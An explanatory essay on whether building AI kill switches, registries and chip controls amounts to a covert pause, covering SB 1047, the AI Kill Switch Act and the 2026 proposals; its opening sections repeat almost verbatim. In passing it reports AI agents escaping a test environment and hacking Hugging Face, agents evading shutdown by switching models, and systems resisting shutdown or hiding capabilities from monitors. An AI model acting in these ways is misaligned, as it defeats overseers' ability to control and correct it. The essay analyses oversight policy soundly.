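# Is preparing to halt AI a pause by stealth? The accusation and the evidence

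## What exactly are advocates of halt preparedness accused of?

Halt preparedness is the work of building the legal, technical and institutional means to stop or slow frontier AI, without deciding to use them. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the training runs, each weeks or months of computation, that produce them. A pause, or moratorium, is an actual stop to some class of that development, temporary or open-ended. Some researchers, legislators and company employees ask for these means and say they are not asking for a pause. Their opponents call this a pause by stealth, but they often mean quite different things by the charge.

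In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Mark Nitzberg, who runs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, compares a kill switch to one big switch that shuts off all the machines in a factory. Installing the switch does not close the factory, and the machines keep running unless someone uses it. The comparison fits a worldwide AI halt less well. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a cut-off at one site is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, while a worldwide one would be "an almost impossible thing to do". Anyone who wants the option of a worldwide halt therefore has to ask for a great deal in advance, including permanent monitoring and agreements between rival states. That is one reason critics doubt the distinction between preparing to halt and halting. Barnett and Scher (2025) insist on it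 in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. They call the whole apparatus an off switch and write that building it "does not entail shutting down immediately".

Governments can also halt AI without preparing. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no way to check nationality at scale, so the order led to a shutdown for users everywhere, with no coherent legal framework to govern it. The order stopped people from using finished models but did not restrict the training of new ones. Much of the argument over kill switches conflates the two.

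Proposed pauses also differ. The open letter of March 2023, mentioned in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (2026), called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a conditional version, in which a developer pauses certain research and development whenever its model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause as well. In October 2026 a group of academics proposed a "hardwired" pause of a decade or so, in which factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* (2026), members of the group answered the objection that this would slow AI with "That, of course, is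 the point," so the accusation of stealth does not apply to them.

Since July 2026, people have also used the word "pacing" for deliberately slowing frontier development, which they present as something short of a pause. Others do not always make that distinction. The Tribune headlined an article *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* (2026), though Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written of pacing the frontier. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, complained that many opponents begin by ignoring both this distinction and the one between groundwork and intervention.

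### Registries, shutdown duties and verification tools

A registry is an official list of developers, models, chips or large training runs that must be registered or reported, and it does not by itself stop any AI activity. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates several such schemes for technological readiness. It rates tracking AI chips through manufacturers and distributors "high", meaning there is no technological hurdle, and gathering chips into a few registered data centres "medium", meaning significant effort is needed. An academic study from February 2024, summarised on Slashdot, suggested a registry with a unique identifier in every chip, partly to combat smuggling.

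A kill-switch mandate legally requires a developer to be able to shut its system down, and may also give the government power to order a shutdown. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives, does both. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power* describes an earlier state bill, California's SB 1047, as the most direct attempt to legislate a kill switch accessible to a government.

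Verification tools let one party check that another has stopped or kept within an agreed limit. A company or country that slows down alone expects to lose ground to those that do not, and these tools are meant to get round that problem. Inspectors can already visit data centres, which Barnett and colleagues rate "high". They give a "low" rating, their grade for ideas without a working prototype, to hardware that reports a chip's location or restricts what the chip may compute. Nitzberg suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could need a message from the authorities every minute and stop if none arrives. Such a chip would combine verification and shutdown, so the three categories overlap in practice.

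The catalogue by Barnett and colleagues covers the halt itself as well as the groundwork for it, so some of its measures go beyond preparation, such as closing chip factories and banning lines of algorithmic research. The three researchers concede that their measures represent a "significant expansion of international governmental authority over AI development", although they argue that waiting would lead to more invasive ones. Critics are right that even the groundwork is burdensome, but whether that burden amounts to a pause is a separate question.

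### Four versions of the charge

Plenty of hostile criticism does not allege stealth. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that officials were very unlikely to stop a cyber intrusion with a kill switch power and more likely to misuse it, and that companies might treat the legal minimum as "a sort of false baseline of safety". All of this could be true even if the bill's supporters want no pause and none ever happens. The accusation of stealth has four versions, which I will call disguise, slope, de facto ban and capture.

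## What exactly are advocates of halt preparedness accused of?

Halt preparedness is the work of building the legal, technical and institutional means to stop or slow frontier AI, without deciding to use them. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the training runs that produce them, which take weeks or months of computation. A pause, or moratorium, actually stops some class of that development, and can be temporary or open-ended. Some researchers, legislators and company employees ask for the means to halt but say they are not asking for a pause. Their opponents reply that building those means is a pause by stealth, though they often mean quite different things by this.

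In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Mark Nitzberg, who runs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, compares a kill switch to one big switch that shuts off all the machines in a factory. Installing the switch does not close the factory, and if nothing goes wrong nobody ever uses it. The comparison fits AI less well. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a cut-off at one site is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, while a worldwide one would be "an almost impossible thing to do". Anyone who wants the option of a worldwide halt therefore has to ask for a great deal in advance, including permanent monitoring and agreements between rival states. That is one reason critics doubt the distinction between preparing to halt and halting. Barnett and Scher (2025) insist on it in *AI Governance to Avoid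 Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. They call the whole apparatus an off switch and write that building it "does not entail shutting down immediately".

A government can also order a halt without preparing for one. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic had no way to check nationality at scale, so the order led to a shutdown for users everywhere, with no coherent legal framework to govern it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The order stopped people from using finished models but did not affect the training of new ones. Much of the argument over kill switches fails to distinguish between the two.

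Proposed pauses also differ. The open letter of March 2023, which Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (2026) recalls, asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a conditional pause, in which a developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities pauses certain research and development, and other developers then pause as well. In October 2026 a group of academics proposed a "hardwired" pause of a decade or so, in which factories would switch from chips that can train new models to chips that can only run existing ones. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* (2026), members of the group answered the objection that this would slow AI by openly stating that as their aim: "That, of course,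 is the point."

Since July 2026, people have also used "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing frontier development, which they present as something short of a pause. Others do not always make that distinction. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* (2026) uses "pause" in its headline, though Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written of pacing the frontier. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complained that many opponents begin by ignoring the distinctions between pacing and pausing and between groundwork and intervention.

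### Registries, shutdown duties and verification tools

A registry is an official list of developers, models, chips or large training runs that its subjects must join or report to. It does not by itself stop any activity. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) graded several such schemes for technological readiness. It rated tracking AI chips through manufacturers and distributors "high", meaning no technological hurdle stands in the way, and gathering chips into a few registered data centres "medium", meaning significant effort is needed. An academic study of February 2024, summarised by Slashdot, suggested a registry with a unique identifier in every chip, partly to combat smuggling.

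A kill-switch mandate legally requires a developer to be able to shut its system down, and may also give the government power to order a shutdown. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives, contains both the duty and the power. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power* calls California's SB 1047, an earlier state bill, the most direct attempt to legislate a kill switch that a government could access.

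Verification tools let one party check that another has stopped, or has kept within an agreed limit. They address the problem that a company or country that slows down alone expects to lose ground to those that do not. Inspectors could visit data centres now, and Barnett and colleagues rate that "high". They rate hardware that reports a chip's location or restricts what it may compute "low", their grade for ideas that lack even a working prototype. Nitzberg suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could depend on a message from the authorities every minute and stop if none arrives. Such a chip would be both a monitor and a shutdown device, so the categories overlap in practice.

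The catalogue by Barnett and colleagues also includes measures that go beyond preparation, such as closing chip factories and banning lines of algorithmic research, because it covers the halt itself as well as the groundwork for it. The researchers concede that their measures represent a "significant expansion of international governmental authority over AI development", although they argue that waiting would lead to more invasive ones. Critics are right that even preparation is burdensome, but whether that burden amounts to a pause is a separate question.

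### Four versions of the charge

Many critics of halt preparedness don't accuse its advocates of stealth. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was very unlikely to stop a cyber intrusion with a kill-switch power and far more likely to misuse it. He also said companies might treat the legal minimum as "a sort of false baseline of safety". All of these objections could be correct even if the bill's supporters want no pause and none happens. The accusation of stealth comes in four versions: disguise, slope, de facto ban and capture.

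The accusation is that advocates secretly want a pause and ask for preparation because a pause would not win support. Proving it requires showing both that they want a pause and that they hide this. Barnett and Scher do want an eventual halt, but they say so in their abstract, so they are not hiding it. A critic would have to find differences between what advocates say publicly and what they say privately, in strategy memos or pitches to donors. A bill would also be evidence if its "preparatory" powers took effect automatically, with no finding of danger and no way to lift them.

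Denials do little to refute the charge of a hidden aim, since someone who secretly wanted a pause would deny it too. Pacing the Frontier, a July 2026 letter, asks Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause". Representative Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, said in a statement from Rep. Lieu's office that AI will keep advancing, "and it should". Actions that would hinder a secret pauser, such as accepting an expiry date or drafting narrow triggers, are better evidence. Aims may also vary from person to person. One of the letter's signers from OpenAI promised his accelerationist followers, who want AI to go as fast as possible, that he would fight "to ensure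 we don't pause forever", while another wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down".

The slippery-slope version of the accusation is that preparing to halt AI makes a pause more likely, whatever the advocates want. If a chip registry raised the chance of a pause from 5% to 6% (invented figures), hardly anybody would refuse a useful registry because of it. If it raised the chance from 5% to 50%, the objection would be serious. So the critic needs to explain how a list of chips turns into a ban on using them, and roughly how strong that effect is. Powers that officials widened without a fresh vote and thresholds that regulators lowered year after year would support the claim. Registries and shutdown powers that stayed narrow for decades would count against it. So would halts that governments imposed with no preparation, because they suggest that a pause was fairly likely anyway.

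Companies already act on something like this worry. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes a letter of 24 July 2026 in which 235 companies defended open-weight models, those whose trained parameters anyone can download. He reads it as an attempt to head off bans or limits, and calls that reasonable given what had happened to one of Anthropic's models. But the argument that preparation leads to a pause is an objection only for people who oppose a pause. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a poll in which half of US adults said that development should be paused. Those adults might see the same argument as a reason to support preparation.

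If the de facto ban version is correct, the mandate stops work without any second step, because no developer can comply. The evidence on this is mostly about engineering, and much depends on how the duty is worded. A duty to switch off models on one's own servers looks easy to meet. The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said most labs have ways of pulling the plug. Clark favours making such safeguards mandatory, so he has an interest in saying this, but Vermeer's unplugged cable supports the same conclusion.

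A duty to guarantee that a rogue agent stops everywhere looks hopeless. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains why in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* (2026). An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the small program that gives the model its memory and its role. The harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code, it can be on several computers, and it can switch to another company's model if the one it uses is shut off. Nguyen says that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that the agent stops.

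Developers of open-weight models are an intermediate case. Barnett and colleagues observe that once a model's parameters are public, preventing their use becomes very hard. A shutdown duty that covered downloaded copies could therefore amount to a ban on open release, while closed labs carried on as before. Cancelled training runs and withdrawn products would confirm the accusation of a de facto ban if developers could show that the duty, rather than commercial disappointment, caused them. A covered developer that passed an audit and continued training would refute it, at least for developers of its type. Slower or more expensive work would not be enough to confirm it, though Reason magazine's example of the American drone industry, which it thinks paperwork and approvals stifled, suggests that compliance burdens can have much of the effect of a ban.

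The accusation of regulatory capture is that leading firms are shaping the rules to hold back their competitors, and that the halt is aimed at those competitors. The Tribune's commentary raises a related suspicion that Amodei's proposals might pre-empt government regulation, and that joint restraint by the largest firms might be "cartel-like". This combines a complaint that the rules would be too heavy for other firms with a complaint that they would be too light for those who proposed them. *Coordinated Pausing*, which supports a pausing scheme, also lists antitrust law among the obstacles to it.

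The best evidence on capture concerns who pays to comply with a rule. Lobbying records might show that incumbents chose the thresholds, and a rule might carry fixed costs that only they can afford. A rule that binds its own backers first counts against the accusation. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to firms with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from the technology, which spares start-ups, although a firm just above that line could find compliance harder than Anthropic would. A firm's gain from a rule does not prove capture, because the firm may have supported the rule anyway.

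### Why the versions stand or fall separately

Moran may sincerely want AI to advance, and a later Homeland Security secretary may still use the powers in his bill more broadly than Moran expected. Supporters often cite their sincerity in reply to both the disguise and slope accusations, but it only answers the first. The reverse is just as easy to imagine. A legislator who privately hopes for a moratorium gets a registry passed, the registry turns up little that alarms anyone, and demand for a moratorium fades. In that case, the disguise accusation would be true but the slope accusation would be false.

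A mandate can amount to a ban without any hidden motive, because its drafters forgot about open-weight models. If it does stop work at once, the slope argument adds little. The accusations of capture and disguise are the hardest to reconcile. A firm that wants to hold back its rivals has good reason to avoid a general halt, which would stop its own training runs too, so a critic who accuses the same executive of both needs to explain how they are compatible. The firm might want a halt that restricts others but exempts itself, or one timed for when it is ahead, but these are much more specific accusations than "they want a pause".

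### Timeline

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause.
- May 2025: Barnett and Scher publish their agenda for an off switch.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department's order leads to the shutdown of Anthropic's two newest models.
- 23 July 2026: Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act in the House.
- 28 July 2026: Employees of frontier AI companies publish Pacing the Frontier.
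- September 2026: The Senate blocks John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, as reported in The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).
- October 2026: Academics propose the hardwired pause.

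## How did the charge arise between 2023 and 2025?

The idea of preparing to halt AI took shape in the months after the open letter of March 2023, and some of its early advocates were frank about where it might lead. One 2023 plan called for a federal regulator that would track who owned the largest computing clusters and license the most advanced projects. In an emergency, the regulator could impose a moratorium itself, subject to confirmation by the President and eventually Congress. The moratorium would ideally last until someone could make a strong argument that the systems were safe. The plan did not call for an immediate pause, because a six-month one would probably just delay training runs that companies had already scheduled, but it was meant to give the world the capacity for a long one. These aims were stated openly, so the charge of stealth does not fit. The slippery-slope version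 of the charge fits better, because the same agency would have held both the licences and the power to stop everything.

### Andreessen's essays and the federal reporting rule

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote two essays in 2023 that became standard texts for accelerationists. *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June, borrowed a distinction that economists draw from Prohibition between Baptists, who sincerely supported the ban on alcohol, and bootleggers, who supported it because they profited from it. Andreessen counted people who feared an AI catastrophe as Baptists. He said the bootleggers were the heads of large AI companies, who wanted regulation to shield them from start-ups and open-source competitors, and he thought bootleggers usually win. This is the capture version of the charge, and it works even if every Baptist is honest.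 He also made a slope argument, though about limits on what chatbots may say. He argued that once a system exists to restrict the worst content, agencies and pressure groups will keep demanding that it restrict more.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down causes deaths that AI would have prevented, and he called those deaths a form of murder. Someone who accepts this has reason to oppose even a registry that makes a pause only slightly more likely.

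On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report their largest training runs, those using more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), to the federal government and to share the results of their safety tests. Sloan (2024), in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, recalls that executives praised the order as "the first time where the government is ahead of things".

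Venture investors and open-source developers were less pleased, and some attacked the rule as regulating mathematics, since a training run is a very long series of sums. Taken literally, that objection would apply to every rule about computers. A stronger objection concerns the fixed threshold. Computing gets cheaper, so a threshold that catches only the largest companies today may catch ordinary firms in ten years without anyone deciding that it should. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) later compared such thresholds to the 1990s export controls on "supercomputers", which would cover today's smartphones. This slippery-slope argument doesn't depend on officials acting in bad faith. The order itself gave the government no power to refuse a training run, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

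### SB 1047 and the shutdown duty

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and California's senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. The final text, archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that June that training the most advanced models had taken about a tenth of the 10^26 operations, so the bill regulated models that did not yet exist.

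Before training a model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly and had to write down the conditions in which it would do so. A full shutdown meant stopping the training run, the model, and every copy or adaptation under the developer's control. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who rented enough power to train a covered model, and had to be able to cut them off. Developers could not release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to the public, the attorney general could sue for up to 10% of the model's computing cost, or about $10 million for a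 model at the threshold, and up to 30% for later violations.

Under the bill, developers would have decided when to shut down, following conditions they had written themselves, unless the attorney general persuaded a court to order a shutdown. TechRound's description of the bill as a kill switch that a government could access is therefore exaggerated, at least for the final text.

In 2024 the press used "kill switch" for two different things. In May, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that were left undefined. The headline of Sloan's article called this a "kill switch", but it was a voluntary promise to pause under certain conditions. In June the Financial Times reported on an outcry in Silicon Valley over the "kill switch" in SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down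 their models without committing them to do so. Someone who read only the headlines could easily have confused the ability to halt with an actual halt.

### The argument about open weights

Computing's *California AI Safety Bill sparks uproar in Silicon Valley* reports that Andrew Ng, who once led AI projects at Google and Baidu, told the Financial Times the bill created "massive liabilities for science-fiction risks". Arun Rao, a product manager at Meta, called it "unworkable". These complaints are about cost and exaggerated fears, and neither depends on suspecting a hidden pause.

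The objection about open weights was the one that fit the de facto ban version of the charge. Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy, so a duty to shut a model down wherever it runs would amount to a ban on releasing its weights. The reasoning is sound if the duty covers downloaded copies.

Many opponents made some form of this argument. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, from a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, acknowledges that the bill was "not targeting open-source development specifically" but calls its effect on open-source work severe. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that August that programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone else might delete. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that developers would stop distributing open models if the law made them liable for other people's misuse, and that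 governments should regulate applications instead. Meta had much at stake because it gave away the weights of its Llama models. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, opponents feared that Meta would close its models, leaving nothing for start-ups that could not afford to train their own.

Whether the duty covered downloaded copies depended on the version of the bill. In the text of early June, a full shutdown meant stopping all copies on computers in the "custody, control, or possession" of the developer or of a cluster operator. An exception covered models under licences that the licensor did not negotiate or grant case by case, which is how open licences work. Even this version therefore mostly spared open weights, though the California Chamber of Commerce reasonably called its language hard to interpret. On 18 June the Assembly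 committee rewrote the definition to list the training run, "a covered model" and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, so a downloaded copy fell outside the duty, and the committee assured open-source users that their models "will not contain an immutable kill switch". On a cautious reading, however, the words about control did not apply to "a covered model". The final text added them there too, and by the time of the veto the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described a duty to turn off models that firms "directly control".

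The amendments therefore met this objection, and opponents who kept repeating it after August were attacking a duty that was no longer in the bill. But the amendments did much less about the second half of the objection, which concerned liability. A developer still had to test whether other people's modifications could make its model dangerous, and it could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. OpenAI's GPT-4 had reportedly been trained on about 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), while OpenAI said that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 samples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or about 65 million times fewer. The committee questioned whether an original developer could guarantee a model's safety across so much later fine-tuning by others, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible."

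Supporters replied in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a developer could open-source any covered model after running safety tests and reaching a reasonable judgement about the risk. That is true, but the judgement is harder for an open developer, because a company can withdraw a private model when something goes wrong but cannot withdraw published weights. A harmless model would have needed some extra testing. The bill would have banned the open release of a model that outsiders could cheaply turn into an aid for building weapons. The committee openly said that the bill prohibited release in such extreme cases, so opponents could call the rule bad but not stealthy.

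### Which objections did the amendments meet?

An earlier draft of the bill came closer to a real pause than the shutdown duty did, though the "kill switch" got more attention. The early June text barred developers from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk remained that someone could use it to cause critical harm. It also offered a "limited duty exemption" to developers who could give reasonable assurance, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The Chamber of Commerce pointed out that a developer cannot test a model before it exists, and said that the bill "illogically prevents them from training frontier models altogether". This was an overstatement, because a model without the exemption was not automatically illegal, but a developer unable to show in advance that its model was safe would have had good reason to worry about starting. The Assembly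 committee agreed that the exemption was confusing and removed it. Its amendments also replaced the bar on training with a duty to take reasonable measures against the risk, and tightened the rule on release. The earlier text had asked developers to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models. The committee feared this might only mean trying one's best, so it prohibited their release outright.

R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* argues that the exemption would write the precautionary principle into law, because developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. In *Lies and deception*, a rebuttal of the campaign against the bill, the journalist Lovely replies that the bill required "reasonable assurance", which it said "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Later amendments lowered the standard again, to "reasonable care".

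| Objection | Version of the charge | Outcome in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can shut down released weights | De facto ban | Met: the duty covered only what the developer controlled |
| Developers must show a model is safe before it exists | De facto ban | Met: the exemption and the bar on training both went |
| Developers answer for what others do to open models | De facto ban | Partly met: a lower standard of care, but the testing duty stayed |
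| Officials will move the thresholds until start-ups fall under them | Slope | Partly met: an agency could change the number of operations but not the $100 million floor |
| Compliance costs favour the largest firms | Capture | Mostly not met: audits and annual statements stayed |
| Executives could go to prison over a bad prediction | None | Met: the signed statement no longer carried a penalty of perjury |

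The campaign against the bill relied heavily on the claim that developers could go to prison. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* quotes a letter organised by the start-up incubator Y Combinator, which claimed that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The June text required an annual certification under penalty of perjury, but perjury requires a wilful falsehood. Andreessen Horowitz accepted this in its own letter and made the narrower argument that officers would have to make uncertain judgements under oath. Wiener complained about both firms' "inaccurate, inflammatory statements" in an open letter of 1 July 2024, and told Lawfare that the prison claim was "absolutely false".

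Andreessen Horowitz, which had stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, sent Wiener a long reply on 2 August, much of it about start-ups. The firm made a slippery-slope argument that the $100 million floor was "largely meaningless", since many start-ups had already raised more than that, and that the agency in charge could widen the definition without any guardrails. But the floor applied to the computing cost of a single model, not the money a company had raised, and the committee's amendments required the agency to follow the scientific literature and recognised standards.

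The firm also cited three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations as evidence that the bill would soon cover more models. That figure applied only to fine-tuning a model already over the main threshold, which no model had yet crossed. Its better evidence was the growth rate it cited, 4.1 times more training computation each year. At that rate, successors to those three models would exceed 10^26 operations within about ten months. The bill would soon have covered more models, but the first would have belonged to the richest companies.

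The capture argument does not fit well with who opposed the bill. The firm said that SB 1047 would handicap entrepreneurs and open-source projects "to the benefit of big tech", and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the committee that it would entrench the largest developers. Yet Meta publicly criticised the bill, and according to the letter itself, opposition came from "nearly every major developer and investor in the AI ecosystem". A rule can still help large companies that oppose it, since they can absorb fixed costs more easily. But if the large companies had shaped the bill to hold back their competitors, it is hard to see why they fought it.

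Accusations of outright disguise were rare. Pirate Wires (2024) reports that critics called the language of SB 1047 "strategically ambiguous", which hints at disguise, but Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that it was "confident that your intentions are to protect the security of Californians". Wiener's own assurances were too sweeping. Fortune (2024) reports that he called SB 1047 a "light-touch bill that's not going to in any way impede innovation", but a bill that forbids the release of some models must impede some innovation. A sympathetic reader could still find it modest, as thezvi did in *Guide to SB 1047*, calling it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get".

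### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) mentions neither the shutdown duty nor open source. He objected mainly that the bill regulated models by size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on a large model's most basic functions without considering whether anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. He worried about curtailing innovation, but he called the bill "well-intentioned" and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

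The opponents got the result they wanted, but the governor did not endorse their charge. His objection that the bill overlooked dangerous small models is, if anything, an argument for regulating more developers. In September 2025, Newsom signed a successor bill by Wiener that required safety disclosures and incident reports but imposed no shutdown duty.

### Chips that someone else can switch off

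The other target was hardware, and in 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed "secure, governable" chips. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explains that such a chip would work only with a valid authorisation, a kind of operating licence, without which an AI system would lose its computing power. Versions of the technology already existed, but the think tank thought they needed to be harder to get round. Countries with access to the chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into every chip.

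Unlike SB 1047, chip licensing could stop a downloaded model as easily as a private one, which would remove much of the practical problem with open weights. But whoever issued the licences could also stop any work that ran on those chips, including work unrelated to frontier AI. This power is far broader than anything in SB 1047, which would have left each developer in charge of its own shutdown. People who worry about a slippery slope therefore have more reason to worry about chip licensing than about the bill.

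Congress took up a narrower idea in May 2025. The Chip Security Act would have required advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they could be exported, mainly to catch smuggling to China. It would not have required a remote off switch, but it would have directed the Commerce Department to study what further mechanisms chips might need. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, to answer claims that one of its chips contained a backdoor, a hidden means of access. In a public statement on 5 August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should not have any, because hackers and hostile governments would eventually find whatever access the manufacturer built in. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government scheme for encryption with official access, in which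 researchers had found serious flaws.

This is mainly a security argument, and it would hold even if nobody ever wanted to pause AI. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to make it, since Chinese customers would not buy chips that Washington could turn off. The argument relates to the stealth charge because location checks could lead to remote shutdown. Reber was attacking remote shutdown while the bill in Congress asked for location checks, so he was answering a stronger proposal than the one most likely to pass. He had some grounds for this, because the think tank's plan showed that people wanted remote shutdown, and the Commerce Department's study could have led to it.

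## What do the 2026 proposals require, and would any of them stop AI work?

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, the agents broke out of the test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. On 23 July, days after OpenAI admitted this, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let the government order a company to restrict or shut down a model.

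The break-in made the bills urgent, but drafters had already started work on them. The text of the AI Kill Switch Act before the U.S. Congress carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the break-in later that week. *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026) reports that the sponsors cited the break-in when they announced the bill. The other bill, the FRONTIER Act, came out of an earlier discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

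One version of the stealth charge is that the proposals amount to a de facto ban, whatever their timing or motive. The test is what a developer may no longer do once a law takes effect.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsor the bill, H.R. 9917. It applies to a company that operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, but only if the company offers the system to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

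Read literally, the revenue condition might exempt a developer's newest and most capable system, because a model released this spring earned nothing last year. Regulators would probably count a company's models together, but the text does not settle the point. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, could settle it when revising the definitions of covered companies and systems, which the Secretary must do within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary must consider the burden on small businesses but could still lower either dollar figure.

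Also within 90 days, the Secretary must issue a rule requiring covered companies to be able to do four things:

- stop a model's inference, meaning the running of a finished model;
- cut off its users;
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

Companies must also report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The Secretary must consider a graduated scheme, in which a company might first slow a system down, disable one capability or move customers to an earlier version. The government's voluntary standards on how to shut a system down are not due for 180 days, so companies could be subject to the duty for three months before they see any official advice on meeting it.

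None of this looks difficult for a model that runs only on servers the company controls. Published weights are harder, because H.R. 9917 doesn't limit the duty to copies under the developer's control, whereas the final version of SB 1047 did. Read strictly, H.R. 9917 would ban the open release of the largest commercial models, which opponents of SB 1047 had feared that bill would do.

The strict reading could be avoided in three ways. The duty concerns the technology "of such covered entity", which a court might take to mean only what the company itself runs. When revising the definitions, the Secretary must consider how developers make their weights available, and could exempt open models by rule. A developer that publishes files and hosts nothing may not be covered. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) reports that he told CNBC the bill was urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" were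 already hacking other companies, so open release was probably not his main worry. But California's legislators fixed this problem with a few words about control, and H.R. 9917 can fairly be criticised for omitting them.

#### What counts as loss of control

The Secretary can order a shutdown only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind is unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. The other kinds do not require harm. They occur when a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring mechanism, or, in a "loss-of-control scenario", pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

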